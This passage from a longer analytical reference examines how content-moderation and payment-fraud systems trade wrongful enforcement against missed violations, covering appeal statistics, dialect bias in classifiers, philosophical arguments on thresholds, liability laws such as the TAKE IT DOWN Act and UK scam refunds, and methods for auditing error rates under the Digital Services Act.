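The ban in this case was correct. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta missed both posts until the journalist complained to people she knew at the company. After her contacts' first complaint, Meta removed only a sexual insult. It acted on the threats only after a second complaint. The Board pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

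Meta had restricted the same account ten times in the preceding year, seven times for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it had almost no middle option like the CAPTCHA in the earlier example. Without one, a system that avoids wrongful bans has to leave more of the dangerous accounts alone. The Board suggested suspending a user's ability to post for a set period.

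### Copyright notices

In copyright takedown, a rights holder or its software usually sends the platform a notice, and the platform risks legal liability if it ignores a valid one. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 requests out of 108 million in a public archive, most of them automated requests to remove links from Google's search results. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would amount to about 4.5 million requests in the whole archive. In 28.4%, features such as a possible fair-use defence raised questions about the request's validity. The study measured errors in the requests, and Google may have refused some of the bad ones.

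YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with a library of files from rights holders, who can then block a matching video or take its advertising revenue. YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) counted more than 722 million claims in the first half of that year. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, and 60% of the disputes, about 2.2 million, ended in the uploader's favour.

Accounts can stay banned even after a complaint is withdrawn. One commenter in the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* wrote that a copyright holder had formally withdrawn every complaint, but that there was still no way to recover the banned accounts.

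### Why appeals understate wrongful enforcement

The Content ID figures give an error rate of 0.3% (2.2 million successful disputes divided by all claims) only if every undisputed claim was valid. If 2% of the undisputed claims were wrong, there would be another 14 million errors, more than six times the number found through disputes. Uploaders may leave a wrongful claim undisputed because the video earns little, or because a rights holder who rejects the dispute can escalate to a formal takedown request that puts the whole channel at risk.

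The number of wrongful removals matters more than the figures appeals produce, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. One hundred people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 100 people whose posts did break a rule. Reviewers restore 60 posts, all of them wrongly removed.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| True share of removals that were wrong | 10% |
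| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 0.6% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 30% |

The number of reversals understates the errors because most wronged authors never appeal and reviewers reject some who do. The share of appeals that succeed overstates the error rate here because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it could as easily understate it if many guilty users appealed routinely. The same problem affects the appeal statistics that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish. A change in the reversal rate may mean that the platform is making more mistakes, or only that it has made the appeal button easier to find.

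Sampling removals, as Meta does, avoids this problem because it includes people who never complain. But it can't correct for mistakes that the reviewers share with the original system, and some groups suffer from such mistakes more than others.

### Dialect and language

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. On one collection, a model flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in that dialect and 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

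Much of the bias came from the labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. A model trained by reinforcement learning to match biased labels earns its full reward for repeating the annotators' mistakes. A precision check that relies on similar annotators will count the resulting wrongful removals as correct. The 46% may be an underestimate because it treats the original labels as the truth.

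Today's language models can still treat speakers of different dialects unequally, even though they are far stronger than the tweet classifiers of 2019 and understand dialect much better. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models, including GPT-4, matched texts in African American and standard American English and asked for judgements about the writers. The models were more likely to suggest convicting the speakers of African American English in hypothetical criminal trials. The study did not test moderation, but a moderation model that reads an account's recent posts, as in Liu and colleagues' example prompt at Meta, could form an impression of the writer from the same kind of material.

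A platform can over-enforce its rules in one language while under-enforcing them in another. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to review its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta had over-enforced its rules on Arabic content and under-enforced them on Hebrew content, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Average enforcement across both languages could have looked reasonable even though Arabic speakers lost innocent posts to the classifier and the targets of hostile Hebrew posts went without its protection.

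### How much of this comes from automated systems?

Few of these figures isolate automated decisions. Meta's precision measure counts wrongful removals by automated systems and human reviewers together. The fall from 35 million to 17.2 million removals, however, specifically concerns automated detection. Many banned users blame artificial intelligence, often because a rejection arrived within minutes, but they cannot check whether it was responsible. The Oversight Board recommended a dashboard showing users, among other things, what role AI played in moderating their posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

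Even less is known about reinforcement learning. Meta has used it to select training examples for hate-speech classifiers and to train moderation models, but its published error figures don't separate those systems' decisions from the rest. The disparities above are evidence of how labels, rules and thresholds can affect different groups, but they don't measure the harm done by any particular reward.

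Language models are taking over more of the work. In late 2025 Meta said that it would move to them over the next few years, after one test in which they detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing automated and human review. In the first half of 2026 it used them to close gaps in enforcement against adult nudity on Facebook. Meta credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which means fewer missed violations. It gives no precision figure for nudity alone, so we don't know how many pictures it wrongly removed.

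### When fewer errors means different victims

Wrongful removals tend to fall on different people from missed violations and to be spread more thinly. Meta's 52.7 million wrongful removals in a quarter were spread over a very large number of users, most of whom probably lost a post or two. Abuse often concentrates on a few people. In CCDH's sample, the average member of Congress received 18 violent threats in the six months before Meta's change and 76 in the six months after, or about three a week. Preventing millions of small losses may well outweigh that harm in total, but it does not compensate the lawmakers.

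Wrongful removals can be just as concentrated. If a classifier misreads one dialect, its speakers lose posts repeatedly, and under a strike system those removals can add up to a lost account. A user whose posts each have a 1% chance of wrongful removal can expect one strike per hundred posts, while a user with a 5% chance can expect five. Because penalties grow with each strike, the second user may lose an account while the first gets a warning.

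Some communities suffer from both wrongful and missed enforcement. Good told the Australian commission that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Jewish users had described losing posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. Classifiers have difficulty distinguishing a post that quotes an insult to condemn it from the insult itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cautiously welcomed Meta's announcement in January 2025. EFF (2025) wrote that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and that reports that week suggested some of them were "heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content".

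Moving the threshold does little for these users, because their replies stay up or come down together with the attacks on them. The system can remove the attacks and keep the replies only if it gets better at telling them apart, for example by reading the whole conversation instead of a single post.

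## Who decides how many wrongful actions are acceptable, and on what grounds?

Any decision threshold trades losses to some people against losses to others, and error rates alone are not enough to compare those losses. Philosophers of science worked on the same problem long before platforms had classifiers, because a scientist can also make two kinds of error: accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

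### Why a threshold is a moral judgment

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". A laboratory checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient needs far more certainty than a factory checking a batch of belt buckles, because a death is ethically worse than a broken buckle.

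Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists compare cancer rates in rats given dioxin and rats not given it. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. False positives lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, and false negatives lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. A larger experiment would reduce both errors, as a better classifier would, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, so toxicologists have to choose which error to risk more.

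Later writers extended the point to software. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses courts that use risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial. The right threshold depends on how the court values correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, since jailing someone who would have offended may still violate that person's rights. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) gives the example of software that looks for diseased cells in medical images, where a miss leaves a patient untreated and a false alarm can lead to needless surgery. It cites Kraemer and colleagues, who had concluded that two people with different values may rationally design such software differently.

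In this argument, the damage a wrongful ban would do is a reason to demand more proof that the user broke a rule. Values still don't replace evidence, so a platform's dislike of a user is no reason to believe that the user broke one.

### Can engineers supply probabilities and leave the judgment to others?

The best-known reply, which Douglas traces to the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, is that scientists should let the people who use their results weigh the consequences of error. In enforcement, engineers would build a model that estimates the probability of a violation, such as 70%, and a policy team, regulator or court would choose the threshold for acting.

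Rudner's answer was that reporting a probability of, say, 70% still requires a value judgment, because it means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. This is not very convincing. An estimate can be wrong and do harm, but unlike a verdict, it leaves the choice of threshold open. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

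Douglas's stronger answer is that scientists make value-laden choices before anyone else sees a result. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin and liver cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and a regulator who receives only the final count cannot undo that choice.

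The labels used to train moderation models raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model cannot tell 1,000 posts apart. Of these, 300 clearly break a rule, 500 clearly do not, and 200 are doubtful. If the labelling instructions count doubtful posts as violations, a perfectly calibrated model will give every post a 50% probability of being a violation. If they give authors the benefit of the doubt, the probability will be 30%. With a removal threshold of 40%, all 1,000 posts come down under the first instructions and none under the second. The policy team that chose the threshold may never know that the labelling instructions determined the outcome.

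Reinforcement learning can also take away the choice of threshold. In the Chinese payment-fraud models described earlier, the training mix determined how heavily wrongful blocks weighed against missed fraud, and nobody had chosen that weighting. In Meta's experimental moderation models, moving the threshold changed few decisions. Because training has already set the balance in models like these, engineers can leave the judgment to others only by training the model to report usable probabilities, or by training several models with different balances and letting someone else pick one.

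According to *Inductive Risk*, one reading of Rudner's argument applies it only to policy advice and perhaps to rushed science. Even that narrow reading would cover enforcement. A post stays visible while a platform waits for better evidence, so delaying the decision has the same effect as deciding to leave it up.

### Ten guilty persons

The most famous ratio for weighing wrongful punishment against missed punishment comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) quote his maxim in *How do you feel?*, a survey about hate speech moderation: "Better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If one wrongful punishment is as bad as ten escapes, the threshold for acting is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91%.

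The alternative is to minimise total harm, which means working out the ratio afresh for each kind of action. The harms in this table are invented, but they show how far apart the two approaches can be:

| Action | Harm if wrongful | Harm if a violation is missed | Threshold for least total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a post that seems to threaten someone | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Hold a payment until the customer answers a call | 1 | 50 | 2% |
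| Freeze a payment and the customer's account for weeks | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Permanently close an account that provides someone's living | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Blackstone's ratio would require 91% in every row. It best suits permanent bans, in the last row, because they resemble punishment and the platform itself inflicts harm it may be unable to repair.

The maxim fits removed posts and held payments less well. A customer can confirm an honest payment within minutes, and a platform can restore a post, although a restored post about yesterday's news may get few readers. The maxim also contrasts an innocent person who suffers with a guilty one who escapes, but in moderation and fraud a missed violation often has an innocent victim too.

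Minimising total harm can justify ruining one person if enough others benefit slightly. A platform could therefore weigh total harm for actions it can quickly undo, but require near-certainty before it permanently closes an account.

Blackstone's ratio compares how bad the two kinds of error are, so it should not serve as a target for how many of each a system makes. The system in this reference's first example made 9,900 wrongful removals and missed 1,000 violations, almost exactly the reverse of Blackstone's ten missed for each wrongful one. But a system that never acted would meet any such target, no matter how many victims it left unprotected.

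### Capping wrongful actions: Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot

A company can calculate a ratio from expected financial losses, but the payment systems described earlier show that it tends to count only its own. Another approach is to state how much wrongful enforcement is acceptable and catch as many violations as possible within that limit.

ClueBot NG automatically reverses vandalism on Wikipedia. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, a person chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate, and the software calculates the threshold for reversing an edit from volunteer-reviewed edits that it did not train on. In mid-2024 the limit was 0.1% of constructive edits, and the bot caught about 40% of vandalism. At an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. Extra filters, such as a list of trusted users, further reduce wrongful reversals.

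The change from 0.25% to 0.1% implies a judgment about how many missed acts of vandalism are as bad as one false positive. That number depends on how common vandalism is, so a fixed limit on the false positive rate doesn't fix it. If 5% of 100,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter limit spares about 143 constructive edits and lets through 750 more acts of vandalism, or about five for each edit spared. The figure would be about 11 if 10% of edits were vandalism, and about one if 1% were.

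The limit on wrongful reversals on Wikipedia is strict, even though they do little lasting harm because the editor can redo the edit. One reason a strict limit is workable is that human volunteers also remove vandalism and can catch what the bot misses. The public can see the limit and the resulting share of vandalism the bot catches, editors can report mistakes, and any administrator can switch the bot off.

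### Asking people to choose between outcomes

Few people can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced metric elicitation, which works out the answer from simpler choices. A person sees the results of two systems and picks the better one. Each weighting of false alarms against misses has one best threshold, so a program can search for the threshold whose results the person likes most. In each round, the person makes four comparisons across the remaining range of thresholds, and the program then discards half of that range.

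Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try this with real people. They asked ten participants to choose between cancer tests, using charts of the right and wrong results among 100 patients. The weights they published imply the following ratios:

| Participants | Preferred threshold | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer |
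|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 6 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 35.9% | 1.8 |

All ten participants considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The ratios still predicted their choices in 15 further comparisons fairly well, matching at least 87% of choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. Ali and colleagues did not test whether a participant's rough guess at a ratio would have predicted these choices as well.

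The higher ratios are imprecise. The search stopped once it had narrowed the threshold to a range about three percentage points wide, so a ratio of 31 could be anything from 20 to 63. Participants said the choices would have been easier if someone had first described how each error affects a patient. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the method to costs and rewards beyond the counts of right and wrong answers.

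Someone still has to combine the answers. The ten ratios average 10.6, but the ten thresholds average 15.5%, which corresponds to a ratio of only 5.5. Both are reasonable ways to average the same preferences, but averaging the ratios gives a missed cancer almost twice as much weight.

### Surveying users

Lammerts and colleagues asked people how they felt about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. After a pilot with 24 people, they split 136 regular social media users equally between two rating scales. One scale had 100 levels. The other was open-ended, so a participant who felt twice as strongly could give a number twice as large. Negative numbers meant disagreement with the platform's decision.

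| Platform's decision | Open-ended scale | 100-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Flags hate speech | +18.2 | +77.0 |
| Leaves an innocent post alone | +36.3 | +86.3 |
| Flags an innocent post | −16.7 | −51.0 |
| Misses hate speech | −28.1 | −62.4 |
| Sends the post to a human moderator | −4.8 | −16.4 |

On both rating scales in Lammerts and colleagues' study, participants disliked missed hate speech more than the flagging of an innocent post. The researchers nevertheless conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, and they cite Blackstone in support.

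The threshold also depends on the ratings for correct decisions. On the open-ended scale, a miss is rated 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag, so the two errors alone give a threshold of 37%. But the formula uses the full difference between the ratings for a right and a wrong decision, which is 53 points for an innocent post and 46 for hate speech. This raises the threshold to 53%. On the 100-level scale, the same step raises it from 45% to 50%. Overall, the survey supports treating the two errors about equally, which is neither Blackstone's view nor its opposite.

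The amount of work human moderators would get also depended on whether satisfaction with correct decisions was counted. When Lammerts and colleagues applied all the open-ended ratings to three hate-speech classifiers, the best policy was to let the software decide almost everything. Without credit for correct decisions, it was to send moderators 20–32% of posts similar to the training data and at least 98% of posts from a different collection.

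The participants were onlookers, and nobody had removed their posts or threatened them. A panel of affected people could include sellers who had lost accounts, targets of abuse and victims of fraud. They could hear how each kind of error had harmed people before choosing between outcomes. The choice of members would strongly influence the result, because people who have suffered one kind of error may underrate the other. The organiser would also need to look for people who had left the platform without complaining.

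### How liability changes the price of an error

A company's own ratio depends partly on which errors the law makes it pay for. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models this for classifiers and shows that the best threshold shifts with the relative cost of the two errors and with how much the company fears a rare but very large loss. Several current laws put a price on one error and little or none on the other:

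| Law | Missed violation | Wrongful action |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices | The host may become liable for its user's infringement | No liability for good-faith removal if the host follows the procedure for restoring material |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Up to $53,088 per violation | No liability for good-faith removal |
| UK scam reimbursement | The two payment firms share the refund, up to £85,000 per claim | No set price |
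| UK guidance on hash matching | Possible penalties for inadequate systems | A factor the platform must consider |

### Removal on request in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. The U.S. Code's *Notice and removal of nonconsensual intimate visual depictions* requires a removal request to include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that publication was not consensual, and contact details. After receiving a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

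Suppose a site gains $1 from keeping an image up and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that ignoring a valid request will bring the maximum penalty of about $53,000. Ignoring a valid request then costs $53 on average, while a wrongful removal costs $1, so the site does best financially by removing any image with more than about a 2% chance of falling under the Act.

For real intimate images, such a low threshold may well minimise total harm, since copies can spread within hours and a wrongful removal usually does little harm to the uploader. The danger is false requests, for instance from someone who wants to suppress a lawful picture. The Act protects a platform that removes an image only if it acts in good faith on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, so a platform that removes everything on request might not be protected. But an uploader would have to bring a legal claim to test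 this, and few have a claim against a platform for taking down a post.

Copyright law gives uploaders more help than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. An American uploader can answer a copyright takedown notice with a counter-notice, and the host must then generally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can be liable for damages. The newer law has no counter-notice and no liability for fraudulent requests, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Lawmakers may have left out the counter-notice to spare victims a further confrontation.

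The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the 48-hour rule in May 2026 (FTC, 2026). It has since warned 12 companies whose software creates fake nude images, saying they appeared to lack a removal process. In September it was asking the public, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive or how many removals prove wrong, so its effect on lawful images will be hard to measure.

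### Refunds for scam victims in the United Kingdom

Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund.

The biggest change was for receiving firms, which previously had little financial reason to stop fraudsters from using their accounts. Suppose a firm receives a £1,000 payment, and checking it would cost the firm £5 if the payment is honest. A firm that bears none of the loss from fraud has no financial reason to check. Once a missed scam costs it £500, checking saves money on average whenever the probability of fraud is above 1%.

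*Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), which the British Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, reports that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams was about 21% lower in the refund rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all losses, including losses outside the rule, and the PSR says firms now refund 97% of the claims the rule covers. The rule lets firms refuse to refund customers who did not take enough care, but according to the PSR (2026), firms rejected only 3% of claims on that ground in the first 18 months.

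It is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics gives weight to the finding that scams fell most at the firms that had had the most fraud, but unusually high figures tend to fall back anyway. Some victims also take a long time to realise they were scammed, which could make the first year look better than it was. On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the rule. In interviews, firms named refunds as an important reason for stronger controls, which suggests the rule had some effect.

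The evaluation covers honest customers in much less detail. It found that stronger controls seem to have made some payments more difficult, but found limited evidence of serious wider harm. Its estimated net benefit of £17–29 million a year is the value of the fall in scams minus the firms' extra costs of £44–56 million, and doesn't account for the harm from delays to honest payments. If each delay did £10 of harm to the customer, between 1.7 and 2.9 million additional delays a year would cancel the benefit.

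### Rules that leave the ratio open

British rules on child sexual abuse images let each platform choose its own balance between wrongful and missed detections, but the platform must be able to defend its choice to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Some platforms must use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known illegal images. Accepting looser matches catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Ofcom's code of practice tells platforms to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, but gives no numerical target. Platforms should consider the risk of such images on their service, the share of detections that are wrong, and how well their other checks catch those mistakes. Human moderators should also review an appropriate proportion of the detections.

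The European Union's AI Act, which regulates how companies build and supervise certain systems, does not set a cost ratio either. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

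There are practical reasons to regulate fraud detection more lightly, since banks must act within seconds and explanations can teach fraudsters what to avoid. But the exception does not depend on the size of the harm. A bank's model for refusing a €500 loan is classed as high-risk, while its model for freezing a €500 payment is not, even though the frozen money already belongs to the customer.

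## How can anyone check which errors a system was built to prefer?

Most of the laws just described let the company decide how to balance the two kinds of error, so outsiders have to work out which balance it chose or ended up with. An auditor can read the system's design, study its decisions near the threshold, count its errors on a fresh sample, or compare how often it wrongly acts against different groups.

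### Reading the reward and the training data

An auditor with access to the code and training data can calculate the effective cost ratio. The penalties alone are a poor guide to it. Suppose a moderation system uses the same rewards as the ransomware detector described earlier, with penalties in a ratio of 4:1 and +1 for every correct answer.

1. Including the reward for correct answers lowers the ratio to 2:1.
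2. If the developers used GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation, the ratio becomes 1:1.
3. If half the training posts broke a rule but only 1% of live posts do, violations were 99 times as common in training, relative to innocent posts. The ratio becomes 99:1.

The finished system would remove any post with more than a 1% chance of breaking a rule, although its penalties suggest a threshold of 20%. The auditor also has to look for details such as the cap in eBay's 2026 reward, and for any threshold or budget that the company applies after training, since either can override the rest.

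Sometimes the code shows that nobody chose a cost ratio. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program for examining models, which finds the best threshold for a given cost ratio. If the user doesn't enter a ratio, the program uses 1.0 and picks the threshold with the highest accuracy.

An auditor can't tell from the design whether training achieved it. The Mastercard models discussed earlier probably never reached the thresholds their rewards implied. The calculation also doesn't show whether a ratio is reasonable. To judge that, the auditor needs a separate estimate of the harms, and such estimates can be vague. In bankruptcy prediction, Lombardo and colleagues cite one estimate that a missed bankruptcy is as bad as about 35 false alarms and another that puts the figure between 10 and 50. The second estimate is consistent with any threshold from 2% to 9%.

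### Inferring the ratio from decisions

An auditor without the code can review the least certain cases the system acts on. The share of them that are violations is roughly the system's threshold, the probability of a violation at which it starts to act. Suppose the auditor reviews 500 posts that barely qualified for removal and finds that 100 of them break a rule. The threshold is then about 20%, so the system treats one missed violation as being as bad as four wrongful removals. Allowing for chance in a sample of 500, the ratio could be from about 3.3 to 5.1.

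Average precision gives only a lower limit on the ratio of wrongful to correct removals among a system's least certain decisions. The system in this reference's first example made 9,900 wrongful removals and 9,000 correct ones, an average ratio of 1.1:1. If it ranks posts sensibly, its least certain removals are wrong more often than average, so their ratio is at least 1.1:1 and could be far higher. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) uses average precision to study doctors who assess couples' risk of an abnormal birth. Precision was similar whether the doctors classed the wife, the husband or both as high-risk, which suggests that they weighed false alarms against missed cases similarly in all three situations. The paper notes that precision is an imperfect measure of this.

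If the system gives only verdicts, the auditor can't tell directly which cases were close. The auditor can instead build a separate, calibrated model to estimate the probability that each case is a violation, group the cases by that probability, and find the level above which the system acts on most of them.

A system's decisions don't show why it has a particular ratio of wrongful to missed enforcement. A 20% threshold could come from a deliberate choice, a mix of training examples that wasn't corrected for, or bad probability estimates. Users face the same errors in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

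An auditor can also compare two systems without deciding how bad one type of error is relative to the other. The auditor finds the ratio at which the systems would do equal harm, and people who disagree about the harms can still agree on that break-even point. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' decisions with those a risk-scoring algorithm would have made alone. The judges did better if a false positive is at least about as bad as a false negative. In the earlier example, raising the platform's threshold avoided 8,910 wrongful removals and added 3,000 misses, so it was an improvement if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

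### Counting both errors on a fresh sample

Wrongful removals are easy to estimate because the company has a list of everything it removed. In the million-post example, reviewing a random 1,000 of the 18,900 removals gives the precision to within about 3 percentage points.

Misses are much harder to find. The 981,100 posts that the system left alone contain 1,000 misses, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three. But it could easily contain one or six, and the auditor would then estimate recall at 96% or 82% instead of the true 90%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that measuring a miss rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 randomly chosen posts. In the example, a sample of that size would place recall between 88% and 92%.

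Stratified sampling needs fewer reviews. The auditor uses a second model to sort the untouched posts by how suspicious they look, takes a random sample from each group, and weights the results by the size of the group. Suppose the 20,000 most suspicious posts contain 800 of the misses and the other 961,100 contain 200:

| | Posts | Posts reviewed | Misses found (expected) | Misses each one stands for | Estimated misses |
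|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 20,000 | 6,700 | 268 | 3 | about 800 |
| All others | 961,100 | 23,700 | 5 | 41 | about 200 |

This takes about 30,000 reviews instead of roughly 94,000 for the same accuracy. A poor second model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still judge every sampled post. The auditor still has to sample some posts that don't look suspicious, because they contain the violations that both models overlook.

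The savings were smaller in Wei and colleagues' own tests, where misses were more common. The best methods saved up to half the reviews in a simulation with news comments and 15–42% on six Reddit forums. The researchers estimated that moderators had removed at most 10% of personal attacks on one of those forums, about politics, and at most 84% on another, about legal advice. These are upper limits because they counted every removed comment as a personal attack.

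Reviewers also make mistakes, and these distort recall far more than precision. Suppose reviewers recognise every violation but wrongly call 1% of innocent posts violations. In the million-post example, precision would appear to be 48.1% instead of 47.6%. But reviewers would also count about 9,800 innocent posts as missed violations, so recall would appear to be 46% instead of 90%. Having a second reviewer check every apparent miss would correct most of this error and add little work, since a sample of 3,000 unflagged posts would contain only about 33 apparent misses.

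Second opinions don't help when all the reviewers misread a rule in the same way. Complaints from users can expose some of these mistakes, although they can't measure the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, 2026) shows how to use complaints to calculate a minimum number of errors. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified, regardless of which users appealed. If user reports also lead it to confirm 140,000 misses, its recall is at most 88%.

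The method can't show that a platform met its target, because a platform can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals. The method also relies on the platform's own staff to recognise mistakes on appeal. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried it on real records.

### Comparing groups

To compare wrongful removals across groups, an auditor needs each group's false positive rate. This takes less work to estimate than recall because the auditor needs to review only removed posts. Nearly all posts are innocent, so the total number of posts a group wrote closely approximates its number of innocent posts.

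Suppose speakers of one language wrote 50,000 of the million posts and the system removed 2,500 of them. If a review finds that 60% of those removals were wrong, the group's false positive rate is about 3%, compared with 0.9% for everyone else. The difference in precision would look much smaller, at 40% for this group and 49% for the others. The auditor should sample each group separately, because a random sample of 1,000 removals would include only about 130 from this group.

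A gap in error rates between groups shows who bears more of the errors, but not why. As in lending, it can arise from using the same threshold for everyone if one group has more borderline cases, or from a model that is less accurate on one group's language. Reading the training data and reviewing borderline cases can help separate these causes.

### Why an accuracy figure needs a base rate

Suppose a vendor calls a moderation system 95% accurate because it catches 95% of violations and leaves up 95% of innocent posts. In a test where half the posts are violations, 95% of its removals would be correct. On the million posts, where only 1% are violations, it would remove 9,500 violations and 49,500 innocent posts, so only 16% of its removals would be correct. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter that was also about 95% accurate, but it missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

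A buyer should therefore ask for both error rates and for the share of violations in the test. If the vendor gives accuracy, precision and recall from one test, the buyer can calculate that share:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong, and the denominator is the number of misses and wrongful actions per real violation.

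### What platforms report in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. At first, companies chose their own measures. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% and TikTok an "error rate" of 1.4%. These two rates are not comparable.

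Standard templates now include accuracy, precision and recall, and the method used to measure them. Companies had to start collecting data for the templates in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*, and the first reports were due in early 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results for eight social networks. The last column applies the formula above to those figures.

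| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
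| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The implied shares are approximate because of rounding, and they are valid only if each company calculated its three figures from the same set of cases. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set, so they may be averages over countries or come from different tests.

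YouTube's figures for user content imply that its automated systems caught about one violation in 670, though YouTube may have counted something unusual as a violation. A system that did nothing would have had almost exactly the same accuracy, so the accuracy figure alone would not have shown how few violations the systems caught.

The high implied shares for TikTok, X and Pinterest suggest that these companies tested their systems mainly on content that a person or an automated system had already flagged. If so, their recall figures leave out violations that were never flagged. Facebook's recall of 52% may therefore reflect a harder test rather than worse enforcement.

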